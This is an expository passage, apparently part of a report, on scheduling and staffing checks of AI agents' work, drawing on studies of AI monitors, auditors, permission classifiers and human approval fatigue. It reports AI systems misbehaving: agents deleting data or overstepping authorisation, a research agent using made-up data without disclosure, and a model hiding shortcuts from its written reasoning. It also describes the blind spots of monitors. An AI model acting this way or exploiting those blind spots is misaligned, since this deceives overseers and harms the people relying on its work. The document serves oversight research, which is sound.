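Stopping at regular intervals suits work that is equally risky throughout. If some steps are riskier or slower than others, the company has to compare specific places to stop. In 1983, Toueg and Babaoğlu solved this problem for computations in *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem*. They used dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem first and reuses the answers.

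In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to people who supervise AI agents. They first watched eight people use existing agents. The participants commonly checked whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went back through the steps to find the error, corrected the agent, and waited while it redid the work.

Suppose someone has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let T(i, j) be the expected time for the rest of the job, leaving out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. Let B(j) be the expected time left after a successful check at step j, if all later checks are in the best places. Then T(i, j) is the sum of:

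- the time to confirm the result at step j;
- the chance that steps i + 1 to j are all right, times B(j);
- for each step m from i + 1 to j, the chance that the first error is at m, times the time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m, correct step m, redo steps m to j, and finish the job from step m − 1, which takes B(m − 1).

The calculation works backwards from the end of the job. For each step, it compares every possible place for the next check and keeps the one with the lowest cost.

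In the paper's example, a job has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming takes one minute, and so does diagnosing or redoing each step (the paper doesn't specify minutes). The example leaves out the time to correct an error, which doesn't affect the best schedule because someone has to correct every error eventually.

If steps 1 to 4 are verified, only step 5 is left. Confirming it takes one minute. With probability 0.15 it is wrong, which adds a minute to diagnose it, a minute to redo it, and another round of checking. So B(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + B(4)), which gives B(4) = 1.53 minutes. Working back to the start gives the expected time for each possible first check:

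| First check after step | Expected minutes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.77 |
| 2 | 7.51 |
| 3 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 8.81 |
| 5 | 9.49 |

The best first check comes after step 2. It takes one minute, and then there are three possibilities:

| What the check finds | Chance | Minutes still to come | Chance × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps are right | 0.49 | 3.22 | 1.58 |
| Step 1 is wrong | 0.30 | 1 to diagnose + 2 to redo + 7.51 from the start | 3.15 |
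| Step 2 is wrong | 0.21 | 2 to diagnose + 1 to redo + 5.48 from step 1 | 1.78 |

Adding the last column to the first minute gives 7.51. If both steps are right, the next check comes at the end of the job. The schedule catches errors in the two riskiest steps before the agent builds on them, and adds no separate checks for the more reliable steps.

### Did the extra checks save people time?

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and cooked in a video game. They supervised each task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a check only at the end. The researchers held the agent's speed constant and planted the same error in both versions.

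Checks along the way reduced the average time by 13.54 percent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Of the 48 people, 39 (81 percent) preferred checks along the way, and 7 preferred checking only at the end. Each check took 38 percent less time because people had fewer steps to think about. This supports the idea that part of a reviewer's time grows with the amount of work being checked.

The extra checks cut task time by about 29 percent when the error came early in the task and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Every pair of trials in this comparison contained an error. In a run without one, the extra checks would only have added time, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller than 13.54 percent.

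The positions of the checks may matter less than their number. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that placed checks at random. Their schedule was only slightly faster than the best of these, which used about the same number of checks. But the steps within each task were equally reliable in that simulation, so careful placement could make little difference. In another simulation, where four steps in a row were especially error-prone, the method put more checks among those steps.

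More reliable agents need fewer checks. In a simulated job with 16 steps, the best schedule included a check at nearly every step when each step had a 70 percent chance of success. At 99 percent, it included only one check, at the end. A single final check makes sense if errors only waste time. But even at 99 percent per step, 15 percent of such jobs contain an error, which is a high risk if one of the steps deletes the original records.

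### What if the reviewer misses the error?

Zhou and colleagues assume that a check always gives the right answer, and the interval formulas above rely on the same assumption. But people failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials in their first study.

A missed error can mislead everyone afterwards, because the company treats the work as verified and builds on it. Suppose a job has ten stages, and the agent gets each one wrong 5 percent of the time. Without checks, 40 percent of jobs contain an error. Now suppose a reviewer checks every stage, finds 60 percent of errors, and rejects 10 percent of sound work. The agent redoes whatever the reviewer rejects until it passes. A formula from Zhao, Guo and colleagues gives the chance that an accepted stage is wrong:

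(0.05 × 0.4)/(0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 2.3 percent

Over ten stages, the chance of at least one error is 21 percent. Ten stops only halve the risk, even though each stage has official approval.

Unreliable checks should also be closer together. If each check has the same chance d of finding an error, regardless of who made the earlier checks, finding one takes 1/d checks on average, so the agent has to redo W/d hours of work instead of W. With this change to the overhead formula, the best interval becomes √(d·(V + C)/λ). In the earlier example, a detection rate of 60 percent shortens the best interval from 2.5 hours to 1.9.

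This correction assumes that the company still has a copy from before the error. With the same detection rate, 6 percent of errors (0.4³) would get past three checks in a row. For those errors, a system that kept only the last three approved copies would have no good one left. The correction also assumes that later checks cover the earlier work again. If each reviewer looks only at what is new, an error that passes once may never be reviewed again.

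*Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) works out schedules for computations that combine quick, unreliable checks with slow, reliable ones. Similarly, a company could run automatic tests on an agent's work every few minutes and save the thorough review for the steps where a missed error would do the most harm.

### What if the agent can't redo a step?

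The interval formulas and the recurrence both assume that the agent can go back and redo faulty work, and that another attempt has a fair chance of success. Toueg and Babaoğlu warn that going back helps only with temporary failures, because a lasting one will block the computation every time. An agent that believes a blank means "yes" will probably convert the records wrongly again unless someone corrects that belief first.

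A check has to come before an irreversible step, while errors can still be fixed. In the break-even condition, the benefit of a check depends on L − E, the difference between the cost of a missed error and the cost of fixing it now. E is still small before the step, but once nobody can fix the error, E equals L, so the left side is zero and no detection rate can make the check worthwhile. A later check can still be useful if the harm is growing, for example by stopping further marketing emails to customers who never agreed to them.

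Steps that hide work affect other parts of the condition. The error may still be fixable, but the check takes longer, which raises c, and the reviewer finds fewer errors, which lowers d. In the first example, suppose a check after the step took 10 hours instead of half an hour and found 20 percent of errors instead of 60. The left side would fall to 1.98 hours and the right side would rise to about 10.1, so a check that was well worth making before the step would no longer be worth making after it.

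Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible harm to future work and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions. If step 4 of their five-step example deleted the original data, any error in steps 1 to 3 would become permanent. The best schedule in that example had checks after steps 2 and 5, so the agent would delete the data before anyone had checked step 3. Once steps 1 and 2 have passed, stopping after step 3 is better if the permanent harm would be as bad as losing more than about 4.5 minutes.

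If a check after step 3 is mandatory, the best schedule has checks after steps 1, 3 and 5. This raises the expected time by 4 percent, from 7.51 to 7.82 minutes. The first check moves from step 2 to step 1 because a check after step 2 is less useful when another follows one step later.

The same approach works for a long job with regular checks. The company first puts a stop before each irreversible step, then spaces the other checks between those stops. Suppose an agent works for 10 hours and deletes the old customer records after hour 6. It makes one error per 25 hours, and each check and save takes 15 minutes, as before. Checks every 2.5 hours would fall at hours 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, which would leave the last hour of work before the deletion unchecked. That hour has about a 4 percent chance of containing an error. If a permanent error sets the company back 200 hours, the expected loss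 is 8 hours.

The company could instead keep four checks but place them at hours 3, 6, 8 and 10, with the second just before the deletion. The uneven spacing adds only about two minutes of expected work.

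## Can a reviewer at a stop find the error?

Stopping an agent before it deletes the old customer records helps only if the reviewer notices the false consents. The break-even example assumed a detection rate of 60 percent as an illustration. Experiments from 2025 and 2026, mostly with AI models as reviewers, give some idea of the actual rate, which varies a great deal with what the reviewer can see.

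### What tests of agents reveal about inspection

Most tests of AI agents check only the final result, so they can show that a run failed but not when someone could have caught the error. They can also miss harm done during the run. The agent that deleted weeks of computation to free disk space still counted as having solved its task.

Some tests, such as TheAgentCompany, an early example set in a simulated software company, give credit for intermediate milestones. Milestones show how far an agent got before it failed, which helps a company decide where to stop it. But someone has to define each milestone in advance, and one such as "all records are in the new database" would be met despite the false consents.

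Other tests give an AI model the record of a failed run and ask which step caused the failure. This is closer to a reviewer's job, but the model is told that the run failed, and naming the right step doesn't prove that the model could have fixed the problem. Researchers can test a fix by restoring the system to its state before that step, replacing the agent's action and letting the agent continue, but only if they can reset the system.

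Tests that ask for the faulty step also have a loophole, because a program can score well without understanding the run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always naming the last step gives the right answer 67 to 96 percent of the time on existing test sets.

The shortcut did much worse when Canale and Soulis replayed the runs. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to repair 62 failed runs by changing one action. Its corrections raised the agent's success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it could choose which action to change, and by 28.1 points when it had to change the last one.

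Agreeing about where a run went wrong is also different from being able to repair it. Of the 13 models in the study, GPT-6 Astra most often chose the same step as the others, but it ranked eighth at repairing runs. The models' repair results differed too little to rank them reliably.

### Supervising an agent before each irreversible action

Canale and Soulis also tested live supervision, with a stop before every irreversible action. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one kind of task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy among outdated ones, leave out promotional orders, subtract earlier refunds and avoid confusing the customer with someone else with the same name. A program then compares the refunds, cancellations, stock changes and emails with the correct result.

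An AI supervisor saw the task and the run so far. It could allow each refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment before it happened, or replace it with another action. It had the same choice when the agent was about to declare the task finished. It could intervene only once per run and couldn't send the agent a message. Five models supervised the same 87 runs and weren't told that 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

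To measure the effect of an intervention, the researchers restored the shop to its state just before the agent's action, carried out the supervisor's replacement and let the agent finish. They did this five times, then five times with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. If the agent succeeded four times out of five after the replacement and once out of five after its own action, the intervention had an effect of +60 points. The researchers deducted 5 points per intervention for interrupting the agent. A run without intervention scored 0.

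| Supervisor | Net score, all 87 runs | Failing runs with an intervention (of 62) | Effect in failing runs, before the deduction | False alarms in sound runs (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | 59 | +45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | 62 | +43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | 61 | +35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | 62 | +32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | 62 | +30.6 | 3 |

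A supervisor that rescued every failing run and left the sound ones alone would have scored about 65.

The supervisors were good at telling which runs needed help, and much better at it than the monitor used to detect lock-in from part of a run. Repairing the runs was harder. Even the best supervisor, which intervened in nearly all the failing runs, raised their success rate by less than 50 percentage points.

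The false alarms did no measurable harm, but the interventions that Vasudev and colleagues tried in simulated household tasks ruined more than half of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The difference may be that these supervisors supplied a specific correction.

All the failing runs came from three weaker agents, while 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger one. Supervisors might therefore have recognised the agent's style instead of the error. To test this, the researchers added more successful runs by the weaker agents. Supervisors raised false alarms in 8 percent of reviews of the weaker agents' successful runs and 18 percent of reviews of the stronger agent's. If they had been relying on style, they would have raised more false alarms about the weaker agents.

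### Why some corrections failed

A wrong correction can make things worse. In one compensation task, the agent issued the right refunds but sent an inadequate email to the customer. Nine of the 13 models asked to repair the run afterwards rewrote the email, and after each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund of €2.66 to €12.26, and the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes in five attempts with the original refund at that step.

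Missing actions were easier to repair than a combination of errors. Averaged over the 13 models, one correction raised the success rate by 73.5 points in runs that lacked both a refund and a complete email, but by only 13.4 points in runs with three or more kinds of error. A reviewer at a real stop should therefore be able to send back a whole stage, not just replace the next action.

Some tasks put essential facts in images, such as a handwritten delivery date. In 17 of the 33 failures at this level, the agent never opened an image. These failures were easier to repair than the others, and even two models that couldn't read images did reasonably well, because making the agent open the file was often enough. A reviewer can sometimes find an error just by asking what the agent hasn't looked at.

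### Explaining a failure is different from preventing it

GPT-6.1 Sol was the weakest live supervisor, even though it was among the better models at repairing failures in hindsight. On the same 62 runs, its corrections had an effect of +45.2 points when it saw the whole run and knew that it had failed, but +30.6 points when it supervised live. The researchers estimated a 0.2 percent probability that a gap this large would arise by chance. For the other three models they tested in both roles, the two effects didn't differ significantly.

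GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions came early, about a third of the way through a run on average. In failing runs, 81 percent of its interventions made the agent read another document or record, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors. The agent could still make the same mistake after reading it. GPT-6.1 Sol also produced only about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per decision, while the two best supervisors produced about 5,900 and 8,700.

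A company that chooses a reviewer for how well it explains past failures could therefore choose the wrong one. The company would do better to test candidates on unfinished runs, including some without errors.

The shop is an easier setting than many real jobs because it has written policies and one correct result per task, and the runs averaged only 66 steps. The failing agents were small models that ran without extended reasoning. The researchers kept only failures that an agent repeated in at least two of three attempts, which excluded one-off slips. None of the stronger agent's 210 attempts produced a failure that met their criteria. The results therefore can't show how well supervisors would catch the rarer mistakes of a strong agent.

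### Errors that pass every test

The agent in the customer database example wrote a script that passed its tests but changed what the records meant. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a collection of similar cases for testing whether AI monitors can catch them.

For the part called SilentSwap, the researchers changed five behaviours in each of 100 programs but left the programs' detailed written descriptions alone. For example, a scoring program might start to accept answers with a similar meaning although its description requires an exact match. The researchers kept a change only if the program still passed all its existing tests. For each change, they also wrote a test that the original program passed and the altered one failed, and they hid this test from the monitor.

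The monitor read the description, searched the code and reported five changes. Unlike a real reviewer, it knew exactly how many there were.

Sun and colleagues used several measures, including these two:

- **Location score.** For each change, this measures the overlap between the lines that the monitor reported and the lines that really changed, from 0 to 1. The overlap counts only if the monitor also named the right file and the right part of the code. The score is the average over the five changes.
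- **Change correctness.** AI judges decide whether the monitor fully described the old and new behaviour. A program scores 1 if the monitor described all five changes correctly, 0.5 if it described four, and 0 otherwise. A monitor that explained three of the five changes in every program would score 0.

With ordinary code search, the eight models had location scores between 0.26 and 0.56, and change correctness between 0.13 and 0.69. The researchers then organised the code by behaviour, grouping each result with the conditions and operations that produced it, and linked the code to matching passages in the description. This raised every model's location score, to between 0.41 and 0.71. Change correctness improved less, to between 0.16 and 0.73.

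An analysis of three monitors' misses comes closer to measuring a detection rate. With the organised code, GLM-5.3 correctly located 389 of the 500 changes (78 percent), Kimi K3 located 361 (72 percent) and GPT-5.6 Luna located 279 (56 percent), according to one of the two AI judges. The assumed rate of 60 percent falls within this range, but a reviewer who doesn't know there are five errors to find might stop looking sooner.

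In 69 to 77 percent of the misses, the monitor had the changed code in front of it but failed to identify it. So giving reviewers the right file is necessary but not enough.

The same three monitors also judged programs without being told whether anything was wrong. Half of the programs contained changes that the user should know about. With the organised code, GLM-5.3 flagged 76 percent of the programs with such changes and 12 percent of those without. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 86 percent and 58 percent, respectively.

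If only one job in 20 contained such an error, about three quarters of GLM-5.3's alarms would be false. At those rates, the stop in the break-even example would still save more time than it takes, because a false alarm wastes one hour and a missed error wastes 200.

Sun and colleagues ran the models with extended reasoning turned off or set low, so these scores may understate the models' abilities. In the shop study, a higher reasoning setting raised Claude Haiku 5.5's score for repairing failures from +32.3 to +47.4.

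### When the requirement is missing or the record is long

Another part of AgentMonBench, SpecGAP, tests what happens when the reviewer doesn't have the full requirement. The researchers deleted a few rules from each program's description. The monitor had to notice that the code followed a rule missing from the description and write a question for the user about it.

The F1 score for the findings combines the share of missing rules the monitor found with the share of its reports that were right. A score of 1 means it found every missing rule and reported nothing else. The models scored 0.12 to 0.49 with ordinary search and 0.22 to 0.56 with the organised code.

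A reviewer of the database conversion would be in the same position if nobody had written a rule for blank consent fields. The reviewer couldn't be sure that turning a blank into "yes" was wrong, but could still notice the choice and ask about it.

AgentMonBench also includes 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw each session up to that objection and had to identify the decision that prompted it. Three monitors that read the history in its original order cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67 percent of the shortest sessions, but only 42 percent of the longest. Long sessions may also have contained harder problems, but the drop is a reason to review work while its record is still short.

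### Reviewing research from the report alone

A research report can leave out the evidence that would reveal its flaws. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it. In one experiment, they flipped 20 percent of the labels in the test data, so a method that had learned the correct rule should have scored about 80 percent. One of the systems nevertheless reported 100 percent in two runs. In those runs, it had used made-up data or only part of the data the researchers supplied, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

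They then tested whether an AI auditor could detect four kinds of flaw:

- choosing unsuitable datasets for the test;
- letting test data leak into training;
- using misleading measures of success;
- reporting only the methods that did best on the test data.

For each flaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It judged each project both from the paper alone and from the paper with the logs and code.

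| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects that the auditor flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects that the auditor flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. The logs and code helped most with leaked test data, where correct judgements rose from 45.5 to 80 percent. But the auditor still flagged nearly a third of the sound projects. The researchers planted some of the flaws themselves, and these might be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

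Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from their research agent's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for the false claims. Its F1 score was 0.965 when it had the full research record and 0.268 when it had only the report.

A full record still needs to be easy to search. In a test on another system's record, only three of six auditors noticed that a figure in the report was 58.7 percent when the true figure was 44.3 percent. The relevant summary left out the true figure and only pointed to another file that contained it.

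Queen and colleagues also gave eight human reviewers an hour to find errors in a research paper that the team had altered. The four with only the paper and code reported 21 problems, of which one matched a planted error. The other four also had the research record and an AI assistant that could search it. They reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched.

The groups were very small, the researchers were testing their own system, and the design can't separate the value of the record from that of the assistant. Still, the study suggests that a reviewer who has an hour to check a large folder of unfamiliar code may find almost nothing.

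All these planted errors were false statements about work whose true results were still in the record. An error in the work itself can be harder to find, because the report may match the record. The AI assistant helped find one such error. It discovered that the research agent had downloaded test data it wasn't supposed to use, and identified the round when this happened. The researchers returned to the saved state from the end of round 5, blocked such downloads and reran the later rounds.

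### Do checks at every stage produce better work?

A small comparison of AI-written papers gives less support to staged inspection. In *Scientist Crew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) built a team of 30 specialised AI agents that turn research results into a paper, with a check at each handoff between agents. Software recalculates the numbers, and AI auditors check the citations against the cited papers and the claims against a list of what the data support.

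In five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors and raised 8 false alarms. When the researchers planted five wrong citations and six exaggerated claims in a finished paper, the auditors found all of them in each of three tests.

Yet human raters found as many errors in the finished papers as in those of a single agent without these checks, an average of 1.5 per paper on two tasks that both systems completed. The team of agents had generated about 90 times as much text. Four papers are too few to settle the question, but they show that catching many errors doesn't guarantee a better result. Many of the 85 caught errors were layout problems, such as a table too wide for its column.

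The remaining errors in the team's papers were claims broader than the evidence. One paper stated that wrong labels reduce the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one kind. The auditor had matched a similar sentence to an entry in its list of supported claims and accepted the broader wording. When the same auditor read the finished paper without the list, it flagged the sentence.

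Nguyen and Bagci then expanded the list to include what the study had not tested. Across five papers, including three by a single agent, the auditor now caught four of the five exaggerated claims the raters had found, up from three. Nguyen and Bagci had written the new rules after seeing those claims, so the improvement needs testing on other papers.

A reviewer who checks the database conversion only against the agent's plan could miss the same problem that the agent missed. If the plan says "convert consent to yes or no", a script that turns every blank into "yes" follows the plan exactly.

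### When checking makes errors harder to see

An agent's written reasoning can help a reviewer, but penalising what it contains can make it less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google reported that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning to count shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement.

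This happened through training. A reviewer who reads an agent's reasoning at a stop and asks for a correction doesn't change the model. The risk arises if the company later trains the agent on the reviewers' decisions. The agent might learn to do better work, or to write records that reviewers approve. The inspectors at Hung Hom faced a similar problem, because a cut bar could look properly connected.

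Google gives this case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A company can also have reviewers judge the files and results directly, and keep some of its checks out of training. If the agent's reports improve but its results on those checks don't, the company has reason to suspect that the agent has only learned to look better.

### What the reviewer needs at the stop

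Before the agent deletes the old customer records, the reviewer needs the requirement, the evidence and the pending action.

The requirement should include the company's original request and its rules for each field, because the agent's plan may already contain the mistake. If no rule covers blank consent fields, the reviewer should see that as an open question for the company.

The evidence should come from the databases. For the consent field, a program could show the lines of the script that convert the field, next to the number of blanks before and after the conversion. A reviewer can read that in a minute, which matters if many other requests are waiting. The reviewer should also be able to open the records and the full log, in case there is a problem the counts don't show.

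The reviewer should see the exact command awaiting approval, along with the name of the database and any backups it will delete. A reviewer who sees only the converted records could approve a good conversion without noticing that the command will delete the wrong database.

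## Who should inspect, and how many requests can they handle?

The staffing benchmark for US building departments allows an inspector ten inspections a day. A developer who approves a coding agent's actions one at a time may have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nobody can open the files behind every request, so a company has to decide which requests a person should review and what should handle the rest.

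### What people approve without looking

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67 percent said the same, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

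The survey covered seven types of action, such as reading files that contain passwords, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. These actions may leave no trace in the finished code, so reading the code carefully doesn't make up for approving them carelessly. But the 61 percent includes anyone who often carelessly approved even one type. By type, the share of all developers who did so ranged from 21 percent for password files to 36 percent for outside services.

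Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. All of these figures are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

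### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, the company was reporting 97 percent. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command by having 1,053 paid testers each do a coding session. At some point in the session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

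The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, the 13.6 percent detection rate for an obvious danger is far below the 60 percent assumed in the break-even example.

People seem to pay more attention when they have more to judge. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents and 3 percent of single actions. This favours a few inspections that each cover a whole stage, although users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who read line-by-line lists of changes less often approved four risky types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

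### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight weakens the longer people rely on agents. A person who no longer does the work loses the skill to recognise mistakes in it. If the agent rarely needs help, the person's attention also drifts. The person is then poorly prepared for the rare, difficult cases that do need them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation" in 1983.

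Mitchell and colleagues add that training an agent on the approvals of tired reviewers could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted wrong automated suggestions. They also cite experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Much of their evidence comes from chatbots, older kinds of automation and people's own accounts. The evidence makes a decline plausible but doesn't show how quickly it happens in people who supervise agents.

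One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while the work is under way. They partly agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust.

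Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Reviewers could also write down their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

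### OpenAI's Auto-review

A company can also have an AI model answer the permission requests. OpenAI introduced such a system for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how it works.

Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands without asking. It needs approval for anything else, such as contacting a website. Auto-review sends each approval request to a separate AI agent, which considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says this changes the reviewer but gives Codex no new permissions. If the reviewer refuses a request, it gives a reason, and Codex must find a safer method or ask the user. The system ends the run after repeated refusals.

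In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests. OpenAI estimates that stops fell by a factor of roughly 200 overall.

The approval rate of about 99 percent doesn't show whether the refusals were right. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer that refuses only those ten approves 99 percent of requests, but so does one that refuses ten harmless requests and approves all the dangerous ones. Trębacz and colleagues measured their 99.1 percent rate against requests that users had approved, so it mainly shows that Auto-review seldom blocks requests users would approve.

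OpenAI's researchers measured misses using artificial cases that the reviewer should have refused. The reviewer missed 9.7 percent of cases in which the agent overstepped, for example by performing an irreversible operation or weakening security. It missed only 0.7 percent of three kinds of attack that used instructions hidden in material the agent read. The miss rate for such attacks was 9.8 percent when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious.

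Anthropic tested an early version of its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. It missed 17 percent of them and blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

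Neither system can replace staged inspection. Like the confirmation prompt in the customer database example, each would check only the deletion, not the work that led to it. The agent could have written the faulty conversion script inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check anything. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model that hides its intentions could submit a harmless-looking request.

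### Does a second model have the same blind spots?

In Edinburgh, the architects who could have checked the school walls often worked for the contractor. An AI reviewer has no fee at stake, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent because the two models were trained on similar data.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is:

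p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the first model accepts 20 percent of false claims. The table uses correlations from the study, 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, to compare possible reviewers:

| Reviewer | False claims that both accept | Share of the first model's errors that the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 20%, errors unrelated | 4.0% | 20% |
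| Accepts 20%, different family | 8.2% | 41% |
| Accepts 20%, same family | 9.8% | 49% |
| Accepts 10%, same family | 6.3% | 32% |

In this example, a more accurate reviewer from the same family is better than an equally accurate one from another family. The experiment itself used 15 open-weight models and simple classifiers that read their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for pairs from different families. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The models judged fixed claims, and their errors might overlap more when one checks the other's work.

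Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the panel worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with the roughly 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

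Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the two had no publicly known link. More accurate models also tended to share more errors.

Results from code review are mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

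In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models correct each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, the share that worked rose from 71.6 to 89.7 percent. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, the share fell from 91.4 to 82.8 percent.

A company should therefore choose a reviewer by testing it on the agent's known mistakes. It can also use checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as comparing the number of blank consent fields before and after the conversion.

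### A reviewer's day

A person can't read everything that agents produce. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who went from changing a few hundred lines of code a week to changing 10,000 to 20,000 after adopting agents. *Modern Code Review* reports that reviewers become much less effective beyond 200 to 400 lines, and recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

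Suppose one reviewer has six working hours, divided into 90-minute sessions, and a group of agents sends 720 requests, as in OpenAI's snapshot. Five requests are for harmful actions that nobody authorised. Another nine are for authorised closing steps, such as deletions and mass emails, and two of those nine depend on faulty work. A thorough inspection takes half an hour and finds a fault, if there is one, 60 percent of the time.

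| Arrangement | What the person does | Harmful actions stopped, of 5 | Faulty stages found, of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person at every stop | Spends 30 seconds on each of 720 requests | 0.7 | Close to 0 |
| A model that passes hard cases to a person | Decides 3 requests | 4.5 | Close to 0 |
| Thorough inspection of a random sample | Inspects 12 requests | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| A model for routine requests, a person at closing steps | Inspects 9 stages and decides 3 requests | 4.5 | 1.2 |

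These averages assume a detection rate of 13.6 percent for the hurried person, the rate of Anthropic's testers, and about 90 percent for the model, as in OpenAI's artificial tests. They are only illustrative, but the ranking would stay the same even if the numbers changed a lot, because the person at every stop has too little time to open the records, and an authorised deletion would pass the model's permission check.

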